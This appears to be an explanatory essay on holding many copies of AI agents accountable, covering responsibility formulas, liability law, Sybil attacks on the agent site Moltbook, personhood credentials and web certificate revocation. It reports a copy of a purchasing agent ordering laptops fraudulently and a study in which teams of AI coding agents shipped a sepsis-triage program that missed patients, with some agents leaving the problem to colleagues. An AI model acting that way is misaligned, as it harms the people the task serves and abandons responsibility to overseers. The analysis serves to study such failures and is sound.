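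Real copies fall in between, because models usually choose their words with some randomness and copies accumulate different histories as they work. When In and colleagues had models look for faulty steps, repeated runs of GPT-5.1 disagreed quite often, but much less than different models did. Mixing models also gave better results than running one model several times. If copies of a purchasing agent behave similarly, 11 approvals from one model count for much less than 11 from people who judge independently.

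The software firm could measure how much the copies share by giving copy 11's exact input to 100 fresh copies. If 95 of them order the laptops, copy 11 differed only in having received that input. If only one does, copy 11's order was a rare chance outcome. But a one-in-a-hundred chance of fraud is still a property of the weights and instructions, and a firm that runs thousands of copies should expect it to happen. Copy 11 itself bears little responsibility in either case.

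The firm can then investigate whether to blame the weights or the instructions by replacing one and keeping the other. If replacing either one stops the fraud, the outcome depended on both, and each has degree 1. If either one alone was enough to cause the fraud, fixing one would make a difference only after the other had been fixed, so each has degree 1/2. A fault that was enough by itself gets the lower score because the formula measures only how much the outcome depended on each cause, not how bad anyone's conduct was.

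### When every agent leaves it to the others

Sometimes each agent does its own job properly and the team still fails. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The single agent and the team each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

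No program could achieve both safety and savings, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and treating even 27 of them at $4,000 each would cost $108,000. The agents therefore had to choose between the two. The researchers measured safety as the share of sepsis cases that the program caught.

Each arrangement ran about 30 times on each of five Claude models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. Testing a model alone evidently does not reliably predict how a team of its copies will behave.

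Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, a term from psychology for people's tendency to do less when others could also act. Teams were less likely than single agents to try the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they noticed it. Some agents wrote that a colleague should deal with it.

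Across the five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers adjusted for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. The researchers could not assign those behaviours at random, so the adjustment doesn't prove that the behaviours caused the gap. On the news task, the adjustment explained only 16% of the difference, and that could have been chance.

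Appointing one coder as safety lead, with the power to change anyone's code, raised the team's sepsis score by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety did not reliably close the gap, and neither did having agents review one another's work. On the news task, the safety lead alone made almost no difference, but the lead and the specification together recovered about two-thirds of the loss.

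If any one of the nine agents could have tested and fixed the program, the outcome depended on each of them. Chockler and Halpern's formula then gives all nine a degree of responsibility of 1, which doesn't help in choosing which agent to repair. Because the same weights did much better alone on the sepsis task, the natural thing to change is how the operator divided the work. The experiments covered only Claude models, so teams built on other developers' models may behave differently.

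### Causes that nobody can tell apart

*Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) also discusses ten marksmen who fire at a prisoner when only one has a live bullet and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But each marksman's degree of *blame* is 1/10, because blame is the responsibility a party should expect to bear given what it knows.

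Courts face a similar problem when they know that one of several defendants caused the harm but not which one. When one firm ran all the copies, as OpenAI did in July, a court doesn't need to identify which copy caused the failure. The problem becomes serious when the copies belong to different companies.

In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and pellets hit him in the eye and lip. He could not show whose gun they came from. The Supreme Court of California held both hunters liable unless one could prove that he was not the cause, a rule known as *alternative liability*.

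The rule could work well if two firms ran copies of the same purchasing agent for the furniture maker, with one shared credential and no sensible spending limits. The dealer could sue both firms, and each would have to prove that its copies did not cause the failure. That seems fair, because only the firms control the logs. The rule would also give the firms a good reason to keep a signed record of every delegation, which could show directly whose copy was responsible.

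But the rule requires the victim to sue every possible culprit and show that all of them were careless. If one firm had set proper limits, the dealer could not use the rule against it. If the model is open-weight, the suspects might include thousands of strangers.

*Market-share liability* was designed for larger groups. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiffs were women who developed tumours years after their mothers took DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage. Many companies had made the drug to the same formula, and the women could not find out whose product their mothers had taken. The California court allowed them to recover damages from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market.

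Copies of a model seem ideal for charging by share of use, since they are even more alike than pills. Suppose 20 companies host the same open-weight model, and it gives many people the same harmful advice through services that keep no records. Charging each host by its share would be imprecise for any one claim, but over many claims each would pay for about as much harm as it caused. For a single laptop order, this method would mostly charge companies that had nothing to do with the order.

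The comparison with DES also fails in other ways. Hosts and operators add their own instructions and safeguards, so their products may carry quite different risks even when the weights are identical. How to measure market share is also unclear, because an operator can start a thousand instances for a minute or run one for a year. If the weights are defective, the victim often knows who trained them and can try suing the developer instead.

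*Joint and several liability* lets a victim collect the whole loss from any one party liable for it. In *Summers*, the court imposed it on both hunters. It suits the laptop case if a court finds that the developer's weights and the software firm's instructions both contributed to the fraud. The dealer could then recover €48,000 from whichever company was able to pay, without waiting for the two to agree on their shares.

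The rule does not establish that either company is liable, and it can be hard on a company that played a small part. If the software firm is bankrupt, the developer may have to pay everything. If both are solvent, the one that paid can usually ask the other for a contribution, and they will then need the logs and reruns to argue about how much of the fault was in the weights.

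## Sybil attacks and Moltbook: one operator behind many identities

Dividing a loss among several companies works only if somebody knows how many companies there are. Most online services see only accounts or public keys, and one operator can hold as many as it likes. If 18 accounts give a glue supplier five stars, the review site can't tell whether 18 customers liked the glue or whether the furniture maker's coordinator and its 17 copies each left a review.

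In a *Sybil attack*, one party poses as many. The name comes from a 1973 book about a woman said to have many personalities. John Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that strangers on a network can almost never rule one out by themselves.

### Douceur's results

Douceur had in mind systems that store a file on several strangers' computers, so that no single stranger can lose or corrupt it. If the strangers are all secretly the same person, the extra copies don't protect the file.

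His model's assumptions favor the defender. Every message arrives, nobody can block anyone else, and nobody can break the cryptography. An identity is in effect a public key, so nobody can steal someone else's. But the participants start as strangers, and no trusted authority vouches for them. Each has to test the others directly or take the word of those it has already accepted.

Two participants can directly prove that they are separate only by doing something that one could not do alone. In one such test, a computing puzzle, the tester picks a random number and the newcomer must find text to combine with it so that a standard hash function gives a result ending in many zeros. The newcomer needs many guesses to find the text, but the tester can check it with one calculation.

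Douceur proves that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest participant the system wants to admit can always present ρ identities (rounded down). Suppose the weakest honest member has a laptop that needs a minute to solve the puzzle, so the time limit is one minute. If there are 100 honest members with one identity each, an attacker with a server 50 times as fast as the laptop can solve 50 puzzles in that minute and so control 50 of the 150 identities. Making the puzzle harder would exclude the laptop before it excluded the server.

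Even that limit holds only if everyone takes the test at the same time. If the system tests newcomers as they arrive, the server can finish one batch of puzzles and start the next under new names, adding 72,000 identities a day. Storage tests work a little better. The tester can give each identity a large block of data to store and keep asking for random pieces of it, but an honest member would have to fill most of a disk with the tester's data.

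Vouching doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the system admits anyone for whom five existing members vouch. An attacker with five accepted identities can vouch for any number of new ones, and the server already has 50. Someone with only an old laptop can also cheat if the members run their tests at different times. The laptop can pass the tests of five members under one name, then those of another five under a second name, until it has been through them all. With 100 honest members, that yields 100/5 = 20 names, each vouched for by five honest members.

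Without a central authority, a defence against Sybil attacks needs participants with nearly equal resources, tests that the whole system runs at the same time, and a rule that an identity is accepted only if more participants vouch for it than there are cheats. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic in any large system.

They are even less realistic for AI agents, since a hobbyist may run one agent while OpenAI runs tens of thousands. Resource tests also count machines rather than the owners behind them. If the furniture maker's 18 instances ran on 18 machines, a puzzle would count 18 participants instead of one.

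### What another identity costs

By default, an operator of AI agents can create another identity with almost no effort or expense. A program can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second, and a single instance can use thousands of them. Signatures don't prevent this. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes an identity scheme for agents that uses signatures to stop an attacker from posing as someone else's registered agent, but relies on the cost of registration to stop the attacker from registering thousands of its own.

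With a central issuer, how hard it is for one operator to get many identities depends on what the issuer checks. Requiring an email address adds almost no difficulty. Requiring a passport makes the operator find another person for each new identity, and requiring a company number makes it register another company, which may be easier. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) relays two old objections to central issuers: no single body has the trust of users everywhere, and people avoid services that demand sensitive information.

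Proof of work requires computing power for each identity, and an operator of AI agents already has plenty of that. Proof of stake requires money instead. Suppose each identity requires a €50 deposit, which the operator loses if the identity misbehaves. A thousand identities tie up €50,000, but the operator gets it back if they all behave. At 4% interest, the real cost is the €2 of interest lost per identity each year. A deposit large enough to deter a rich company would keep out most individuals.

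Blockchains such as Bitcoin avoid the problem by giving influence in proportion to work or stake, so an operator gains nothing by splitting one holding among a thousand identities. This protects a ledger well enough, but in an opinion poll it would give people votes in proportion to their money.

*Toward Web 4.0* (2026) treats Sybil-resistant identity for agents as an open problem and suggests deposits, statements from operators or "model fingerprints" as possible foundations. Fingerprints seem the least promising, because they would identify the model's weights, which thousands of unrelated operators may share.

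Social-graph methods require an attacker to win the trust of real people. *SybilGuard* (Yu et al., 2008) starts from a network of people who know one another. An attacker can invent any number of members and link them together, but each link to an honest member, called an *attack edge*, requires fooling that member. Every member traces a route through the network, and an honest member accepts a newcomer only if their two routes cross. The routes look random, but the link by which a route reaches a member determines the link by which it leaves. Routes that enter the honest part of the network over the same attack edge therefore follow the same path from then on. All the invented members behind that edge share this one path, which limits how many of them the honest members will accept.

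In a network of *n* honest members, SybilGuard accepts on the order of √*n* log *n* Sybil identities per attack edge. A successor, SybilLimit, reduces this to the order of log *n*. In a simulated network with a million honest members, SybilGuard accepted about 2,000 Sybil identities per attack edge and SybilLimit about 10. Above roughly 15,000 attack edges, SybilGuard no longer limited the number of Sybil identities, while SybilLimit still held it to about 10 per edge with up to roughly 100,000 attack edges.

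At ten accepted identities per edge, an operator who wants 10,000 has to win the trust of about 1,000 people. That once took a great deal of work, but an AI agent can chat with all 1,000 at the same time, and it needs only one convincing conversation for every ten identities. The methods also assume that honest members are well connected to one another, which is not true of some real social networks. The methods could easily mistake an honest swarm for an attack, since 17 copies that know only each other and their owner look just like invented members behind one edge.

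Yu et al. point out that watching how identities behave is not enough, because Sybil identities can behave well for a while and then do harm that outweighs the good they did. The reputation scores that some public blockchain registries keep for agents have the same weakness.

*Proof of personhood* ties each identity to a human being, so an operator needs another person for each new identity. CAPTCHAs, puzzles that people could solve and programs couldn't, were the inexpensive version. By 2010, according to Porcelli, people were solving them for as little as a dollar per thousand, and programs now solve them too. Idena, a blockchain project, made all its members take a test at the same time, much as Douceur's results require, but some members then rented out their keys. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, scans people's irises and reports having verified about 18 million people.

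### Moltbook: 1.5 million agents and 17,000 owners

Moltbook had hardly any of these defences. It opened in late January 2026 as a Reddit-style discussion site for AI agents, where they could post, comment, vote and earn a score called karma. Humans were only supposed to watch. Within days the site claimed to have 1.5 million agents, and posts in which agents founded a religion or declared humanity obsolete made news around the world.

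Researchers at Wiz, a security company, then discovered that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database listed about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents, or about 88 per owner. Anyone could have registered millions more agents with a simple loop, because the site set no limit on registrations. The site also had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

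The 88 is a rough average. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes linking an agent to a human as optional, so some agents may have belonged to people not on the list of owners. But one person may also have held several owner accounts.

Suppose all 1.5 million agents vote on a proposal and 90% are in favour. If every owner has 88 agents that vote alike, 15,300 of the 17,000 owners support it. But the result would be the same if one owner had used a script to create 1.35 million agents and every other owner was against, so the vote count doesn't show how many owners support the proposal.

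A formula from survey statistics gives a better estimate of how much evidence agreement among agents provides. Suppose *N* answers come in equal groups of *m*, and *r* is the correlation between two answers from the same group. The *N* answers are then about as informative as *N*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent answers. With groups of 88 and *r* = 1, answers from the 1.5 million agents are as informative as about 17,000 independent answers. The equivalent number is about 34,000 with *r* = 0.5, and only about 155,000 even with *r* = 0.1.

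Nobody seems to have measured *r* on Moltbook, but it could easily be high. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that an agent's owner writes the files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules, so an owner with 88 agents can give them all the same opinion. The numbers would be lower still if some owners had more agents than others. Many owners' agents also run on the same few models, which would lower the numbers again, for the same reason that 11 approvals from one model count for less than 11 from people.

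Karma was no more reliable, since an owner's agents could vote for one another. Before Wiz reported the fault, an outsider could also have taken over any agent, including those with the most karma, by copying its access key from the database. Wiz published the record of one agent with 502,223 karma and 18 followers.

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that four accounts wrote 32% of all comments in two weeks of activity, coordinating to within a second. Their share fell to 0.5% after the site intervened. A site can evidently remove such a crude operation, but the same operator could have spread the comments over a thousand agents and a whole day.

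Li also tried to identify which agents were acting without human prompting. Most ran on software that woke them at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggested that a person was intervening. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their mean. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of autonomy, and 54.8% scored above 1, which suggested human influence. But irregular posting could have other causes, and promotional language in the posts didn't predict whether their timing was regular. The more important problem for counting is that a regular schedule doesn't make an agent independent, because one owner can put a thousand agents on a timer.

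After the breach, Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours and cancelled every agent's access token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. This is a rare case of revocation reaching every copy. It worked because agents needed a token to post and only Moltbook could issue one. It was also indiscriminate, and three-quarters of the agents that Li had classed as autonomous did not reappear during the study.

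By late February, Moltbook's homepage displayed a count of more than 2.8 million agents. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers activity up to 29 March, found only 175,036 distinct agents, about 6% of that number, although the site limited how many comments could be collected. Whatever the right figure is, the number of registered agents is a poor measure of how many are active and an even worse measure of how many people are behind them.

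### Linking copies or capping their influence

Owning 88 agents is not necessarily wrong. The furniture maker has good reasons to run 18 instances, and a timber dealer who hears from copy 3 loses nothing if copy 12 is writing to a glue supplier. A strict rule of one identity per party would forbid this ordinary way of working. The number of copies matters when somebody counts them as separate voices or gives each one something scarce.

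Sometimes the other side needs to know that several agents have the same owner. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a buyer on an auction site who makes low offers under several names to convince the seller that an item is worth little. If copies 3, 4 and 5 did this to the timber dealer, the dealer would want to know that the three apparent rivals were one customer, but would not need the customer's name.

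In other cases a cap on the owner's total is enough. A service can give each owner one vote or 100 free searches and let the owner divide them among any number of copies. Caps above one leave some room for cheating. Suppose a forum allows three accounts per person, and six honest people open one each while one cheat opens three. The cheat then controls a third of the accounts despite being only a seventh of the people. Without a cap, one cheat could control nearly all the accounts.

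Adler and colleagues propose enforcing such caps with a *personhood credential*, which proves only that its holder is a real person. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one. When the holder signs up to a site, software on their device can compute a pseudonym from the site's name and a secret in the credential, then prove that the pseudonym is genuine without revealing the secret. A person always gets the same pseudonym at a given site, so the site can count their accounts and ban them from opening more. They get a different pseudonym at each site, and sites cannot match these pseudonyms, even with the issuer's help.

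A person could also use the credential to vouch for AI agents. A marketplace would then know when two agents have the same human behind them, and could suspend that human's right to vouch for any agent if one of the two cheated.

World's AgentKit, which The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* covered in March 2026, already does something similar. A person whose iris World has scanned registers each agent's wallet in a public blockchain record. Exa, a search service for agents, explains in *What is AgentKit?* that it sends the agent a challenge, checks the wallet's signature on the reply, and looks up an anonymous number for the person behind the wallet. Each person gets 100 free searches a month across all their agents, after which the agents have to pay.

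World also tested the idea separately by offering 500 hats for agents to buy, with a limit of one per verified human. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that all 500 sold and that nobody got a second hat by creating extra agents. Charging for the hats would not have enforced that limit on its own, since one buyer could have paid for all 500.

AgentKit may reveal more than Adler and colleagues would allow. The record linking wallets to the anonymous number is public, so different services can apparently look up the same number and recognise one person's agents across sites.

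Porcelli's proposal is stricter about this. EU law requires member states to offer residents a digital identity wallet by December 2026. A person would use the wallet to show an issuer that they hold a state identity, and receive a fixed number of tokens for the month, say. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, rather as someone can sign a sheet of paper through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, so it can't recognise them later. The person or any of their agents spends one token to open a session at a site. If the site accepts several issuers and issuer *i* gives out *k*ᵢ tokens, the number of sessions *N* that one person can open there satisfies

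*N* ≤ Σ *k*ᵢ

If one issuer gives a person 20 tokens for the month and another gives 30, that person gets at most 50 sessions at the site, whether they run 88 agents or none. This doesn't limit how much work the agents do within each session. If the site allows half-hour sessions and ten pages a minute, the agents can still fetch 15,000 pages that month.

The limit works only if issuers are honest and wallets give each person only one pseudonym per issuer. Current wallet designs don't meet the second condition, because a user can delete a pseudonym, create another and get 20 more tokens. Porcelli expects a later wallet feature to fix this, but no wallet has it yet.

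The tokens are also so private that a site can't ban anyone beyond a single session, because it can't recognise the same person behind a new token. A personhood credential would give the site a lasting pseudonym to block. The state can cancel a person's identity in the wallet, but agents can keep using the tokens they already hold until the month ends.

A victim can't use any of these schemes to find out whom to sue. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that holding someone liable depends on identifying them, which a personhood credential doesn't do. Such a credential could have kept the furniture maker's agents from posing as rival bidders, but it wouldn't have helped the laptop dealer recover €48,000.

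### Privacy, exclusion and rented credentials

Privacy is the most obvious objection, especially when enrolment involves a body scan. Some governments have restricted World's data collection, saying it broke local law, though they later lifted some of the restrictions. The usual reply is that issuers should store as little as possible and that cryptography should hide what people do with their credentials. This is a good answer for browsing but doesn't fully cover enrolment, because a state that acts as Porcelli's issuer would still learn who gets tokens and how often. Websites can also still recognise visitors by their network addresses.

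People may also speak less freely just because they fear being traced, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to dissidents. Adler and colleagues recommend several independent issuers so that no single one can shut a person out. But every extra issuer weakens the cap. If the forum that allows three accounts per credential accepts credentials from four issuers, one person can open 12.

Many people could not get a credential. Adler and colleagues cite estimates that about 850 million people have no official identity document and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online. They suggest keeping credentials optional for basic services and offering several ways to enrol. World plans to accept passports as well as iris scans, according to DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*. Accepting passports would help people who live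 far from a scanner, but not those without a passport.

I doubt that "optional" would mean much in practice.

Adler and colleagues expect voluntary verification of agents to work partly because people will suspect that the owner of an agent without a credential has something to hide, but people will be just as suspicious of honest owners who can't get a credential.

The last objection is that people will sell or rent out their credentials, as Idena's members did. Adler and colleagues warn of "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand the account to a bot. They propose regular re-authentication, so buyers can't keep a credential indefinitely, and limits on what each credential can do, so it is worth less to them.

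The limits make a large attack more expensive. Suppose people rent out their credentials for €5 a month and each credential allows three accounts. Matching Moltbook's 1.5 million agents would take 500,000 willing people and €2.5 million a month, whereas on Moltbook a script could register the agents in a loop. But 300 accounts would cost only €500 a month, which may be enough to swing a small vote or bury a competitor in bad reviews.

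Renting is also harder to detect when the credential is meant for use by software. A site that admits only humans may be able to detect a bot on a rented account by its behaviour, but on a site that welcomes agents, the rented account looks the same as an honest one. Porcelli concedes that the token scheme cannot distinguish a person who lends tokens to their own agent from one who sells them to a stranger. Even if a court could identify the person behind the credential, that person might have rented it out for €5 with no idea what the agent was doing.

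## Web certificates: failed issuers, copied keys and late revocation

A rented credential stops working only if its issuer cancels it and the people who might accept it find out. Websites have depended on both steps since the 1990s, and both have failed often enough to give a fair idea of what to expect from credentials for agents.

### How a browser checks a website

When someone visits a bank's website, the browser needs evidence that the server belongs to the bank. The server sends a *certificate*, which states that a particular public key belongs to a domain name. An organisation called a *certificate authority* signs the certificate, typically after checking that the applicant controls the site by asking them to post some data on it. This basic check doesn't establish whether the business is honest.

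The browser also needs a reason to accept the authority's signature. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual chain of certificates. Browsers and operating systems come with a set of *root certificates*. The version of Apple's desktop system in the study had 222. The root authorities sign certificates for intermediate authorities, which sign the certificates of websites. The browser should check that every signature in the chain is correct and that no certificate has expired or been revoked. The server also has to prove that it holds the secret key for the website's certificate.

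The purchasing agent's delegation chain has the same structure as a certificate chain, with the furniture maker at the root and copy 11 at the end. But the furniture maker can vouch only for its own agents, while a certificate authority can normally vouch for any domain. In 2015 it was possible to restrict an authority to certain names, but few authorities did so and few browsers supported it. A bank that chose a careful authority was therefore still exposed to mistakes by any other authority.

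### DigiNotar

In 2011 an intruder took over DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes what the security company Fox-IT found when it investigated. The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June, reached the certificate-issuing servers on 1 July and made the first false certificate on 10 July. One username and password gave access to all eight issuing servers. The password was weak, according to Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach "Operation Black Tulip"* (Prins, 2011).

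DigiNotar noticed false certificates on 19 July and revoked 128 straight away, another 129 on 21 July and 75 more on 27 July. It thought that revoking these 332 had contained the problem. Investigators eventually identified 531 false certificates, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues warn that there may have been more.

One of the certificates DigiNotar missed was valid for every Google subdomain, including Gmail's. Its serial number was not in DigiNotar's records, so a search of them could not have found it. In August somebody used it to impersonate Google to people in Iran and could have read their email. Chrome warned one user, who posted about it on a Google forum. DigiNotar revoked the certificate on 29 August, 50 days after the intruder made it.

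Browsers had used DigiNotar's status service to check whether the Google certificate was still valid. The service's logs contained requests from 298,140 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The number of victims could be higher or lower than the number of addresses, because several people can share one address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never checked.

Until 1 September, the status service answered "good" for any serial number it had no record of. DigiNotar then switched it to answer "revoked" for those numbers. This is a much better rule because it covers false certificates that nobody has discovered yet. An operator could do the same for agents by publishing a list of the copies that are allowed to act, rather than those that aren't.

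Even this rule could not work for DigiNotar, because its software may have been able to make a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a real one. The intruder controlled the servers that held the logs, and there was evidence of tampering. Nobody could be sure which of the affected authorities' certificates were genuine, so all of them had to be rejected.

DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a secure hardware module that staff activated with smartcards. But some servers automatically signed new revocation lists, which identify cancelled certificates. This required an active key, which may have given the intruder the chance to create fraudulent certificates.

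Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gives three reasons: DigiNotar had kept quiet for six weeks, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Mozilla kept accepting certificates from Comodo, another authority that had issued false ones that year, because Comodo had reported the problem immediately and Mozilla could block the certificates involved. An issuer with good records may therefore lose only a few credentials instead of everything.

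Removing an authority can be difficult. Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for public services, at the Dutch government's request, but dropped the exemption after the government audited the company and changed its mind. Mozilla (2011) also found that deleting DigiNotar's root certificate was not enough, because browsers could still accept the company's certificates if another authority had vouched for it. The next update marked DigiNotar as explicitly untrusted. The company later went bankrupt (ENISA, *Operation Black Tulip*).

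One reader complained in the comments that Mozilla had acted as judge, jury and executioner, and had also punished DigiNotar's innocent customers. Daniel Veditz replied for Mozilla that no certificate authority has a right to a place in Firefox, and that leaving DigiNotar in would have endangered far more people. That is a good answer during an attack, but it would be less reassuring if a few companies could shut down all of a firm's agents over a disputed invoice.

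### Certificate Transparency

The main technical response to failures like DigiNotar's was *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs that engineers at Google developed. Before issuing a certificate, an authority sends it to several logs, and each returns a signed promise to publish it. Chrome and Safari have required such promises for new certificates since 2018.

The logs are designed so that an operator can't quietly remove an entry. The log's software computes a hash (a short number that changes if the data changes) for each certificate, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one number remains. Changing any old entry would change this final number, which outsiders can compare with the one they saved. Proving that a certificate is in the log requires one hash for each round of pairing, or about 30 for a log of a billion certificates, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than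 a billion.

If browsers had required this in 2011, the intruder would have had to either publish the false Google certificate in a log, where Google could have spotted it, or present one without the promises, which browsers would have rejected. But a log only helps if somebody reads it, and a small shop probably doesn't have staff to watch for certificates in its name, as Google does.

A similar log for agents would let the furniture maker notice a credential it had never approved. But competitors could also use the log to count the firm's copies and see when it was buying, so the firm might prefer a private log that only an auditor can read.

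### Revocations that never arrive

Even when an authority knows exactly which certificate to revoke, the revocation may not reach browsers. For a long time, authorities either published lists of revoked certificates or answered browsers' queries about individual certificates through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP).

Checking whether a certificate had been revoked slowed the browser, whether it downloaded the authority's list of revoked certificates or sent an OCSP request about a single certificate. Liu and colleagues found that a typical certificate pointed to a list of 51 kilobytes, and that one list had grown to 76 megabytes. An OCSP answer was less than one kilobyte, but the browser had to wait for it before loading the page. The authority could also learn from the request which site the person was visiting.

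The researchers ran 244 tests on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser they tested did everything right with its default settings, and none of the mobile browsers checked for revocation at all. Most desktop browsers accepted a certificate if they couldn't reach the status service, a policy known as *soft-fail*. This policy is understandable because users blame the browser when a page won't load, but it lets an attacker who controls a café's wifi block the status service and keep using a revoked certificate.

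Chrome mostly relied on a short list of revoked certificates that Google sent to every user. Only 41,105 of about 11.5 million revoked certificates, or about one in 280, had ever appeared on it. Coverage was better for the thousand most popular domains, but the list still included only 41 of their 392 revoked certificates.

These weaknesses mattered most after Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used OpenSSL software that became public in April 2014. It let anyone on the internet read pieces of a server's memory, which could include the secret key. Because a thief might already have the key, the site's owner had to fix the software, get a new key and certificate, and then revoke the old certificate.

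Liu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked their certificates after Heartbleed had done so a month later. Even so, the share of unexpired certificates that were revoked rose from just over 1% before Heartbleed to more than 8% in early 2015. Some of the vulnerable certificates that nobody revoked had more than six years left before they expired.

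Browsers rarely checked whether certificates had been revoked, and site owners rarely revoked them, so browser makers and site owners could each use the other's inaction as an excuse. The same could easily happen with agents if laptop dealers find that checking a credential slows sales and rarely catches anything.

Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit and the largest certificate authority, shut down its OCSP service in August 2025. In *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, Aas (2025) gives privacy as the main reason and says the service handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak. Google's certificate authority planned to end its own OCSP service by May 2026, after some customers asked for more time (Google Trust Services, *October 2025*, 2025).

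Firefox now uses CRLite instead. Mozilla collects the authorities' revocation lists, compresses them and sends the result to each browser, which can then check a certificate without revealing the check to anyone. A compressed list can wrongly match some valid certificates, so Mozilla relies on Certificate Transparency logs, which record the valid certificates that exist, to find and correct these errors before sending the list. The 2015 results for Firefox are therefore out of date, though a revocation may still reach users of one browser and not another.

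The other big change is that certificates expire sooner. Industry rules now limit new certificates to 200 days, and the limit will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Let's Encrypt already offers optional certificates that last 160 hours, just under a week (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). Its standard certificates last 90 days, and it plans to reduce that to 45.

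The six-day certificates don't include an address where a browser could check for revocation (Aas, 2025, *Announcing Six Day and IP Address Certificate Options in 2025*). If someone steals the key, the site's owner gets a new certificate and waits for the old one to expire.

### When revoking would do too much damage

Sometimes an authority knows which certificates are bad and browsers would respect a revocation, but going ahead would break too many websites.

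In late February 2020 Let's Encrypt found a bug in how it checked whether a domain's owner allowed it to issue certificates. If a request covered several domains, the software sometimes checked one of them several times and skipped the others. About 3 million certificates were affected, and industry rules gave Let's Encrypt five days to revoke them. It revoked about 1.7 million by the deadline. It left the rest because many sites were still using them, and revoking them would have caused visitors to see security warnings. The remaining certificates were due to expire within 90 days.

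DigiCert, a large commercial authority, had a similar problem in July 2024. It had sometimes left out an underscore when asking customers to prove that they controlled a domain. The security risk was tiny, but the rules required it to revoke about 83,000 certificates within 24 hours. Some customers, including operators of hospitals and phone networks, couldn't replace their certificates in time. One of them, a health-benefits company called Alegeus, got a federal court in Utah to temporarily block the revocation of its certificates. DigiCert then gave customers in exceptional circumstances up to five days.

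An issuer of credentials for agents could be in the same position. If the software firm finds a mistake in how it approved its agents, revoking every credential at once might stop deliveries to dozens of clients whose agents have done nothing wrong. The clients would have good reason to ask for a delay, and a court might grant it, but any dangerous agent would also keep its credential during the delay.

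Automatic replacement makes the choice much easier. A site that already gets a new certificate every few days can get one a few days early without anyone working overnight. Let's Encrypt has since added a way for a site's software to check whether it should renew early. Because agents are software, automatic replacement should be easier for them than for a hospital with certificates installed by hand on old equipment.

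### Copied keys

A certificate ties a name to a key, but it doesn't limit how many machines have it. In *Measurement and Analysis of Private Key Sharing in the HTTPS Ecosystem*, Cangialosi, Chung and colleagues looked for certificates on servers that belonged to someone other than the website's owner, such as a hosting company. By this measure, 76.5% of organisations shared at least one secret key with a hosting provider. An attacker who broke into the right provider could have obtained keys for 60% of the thousand most popular domains.

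These are estimates of possible sharing. A company that runs its own locked servers on someone else's network would count as sharing its key even if nobody else could access the key, though the researchers think such cases are rare.

Some hosting companies put many customers on one certificate. One certificate covered Monsanto, an automobile association, the exercise company Jazzercise and dozens of others. If an attacker stole the key, all of them would need a new certificate. It isn't obvious which customer should be able to revoke a shared certificate, because that would take down the others' sites. Cangialosi and colleagues infer that in practice only the hosting company could revoke one.

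If the purchasing agent's copies shared a key, copies 11 and 12 could produce the same signatures, so no test based on the key alone could accept one and reject the other. Such a test also couldn't distinguish a thief with a stolen key from the real owner, which is why some systems keep the key in a chip that never releases it.

Sharing keys can still have advantages. After Heartbleed, hosting companies that managed their customers' certificates were slower to start revoking them than customers who managed their own, but the companies overtook those customers after about eight days and stayed ahead. However, two-thirds of these companies revoked none of their vulnerable certificates, while some revoked as many as 94%. An operator with one capable security team may well look after a thousand agents better than a thousand separate owners could, but a careless operator puts all thousand agents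 at risk.

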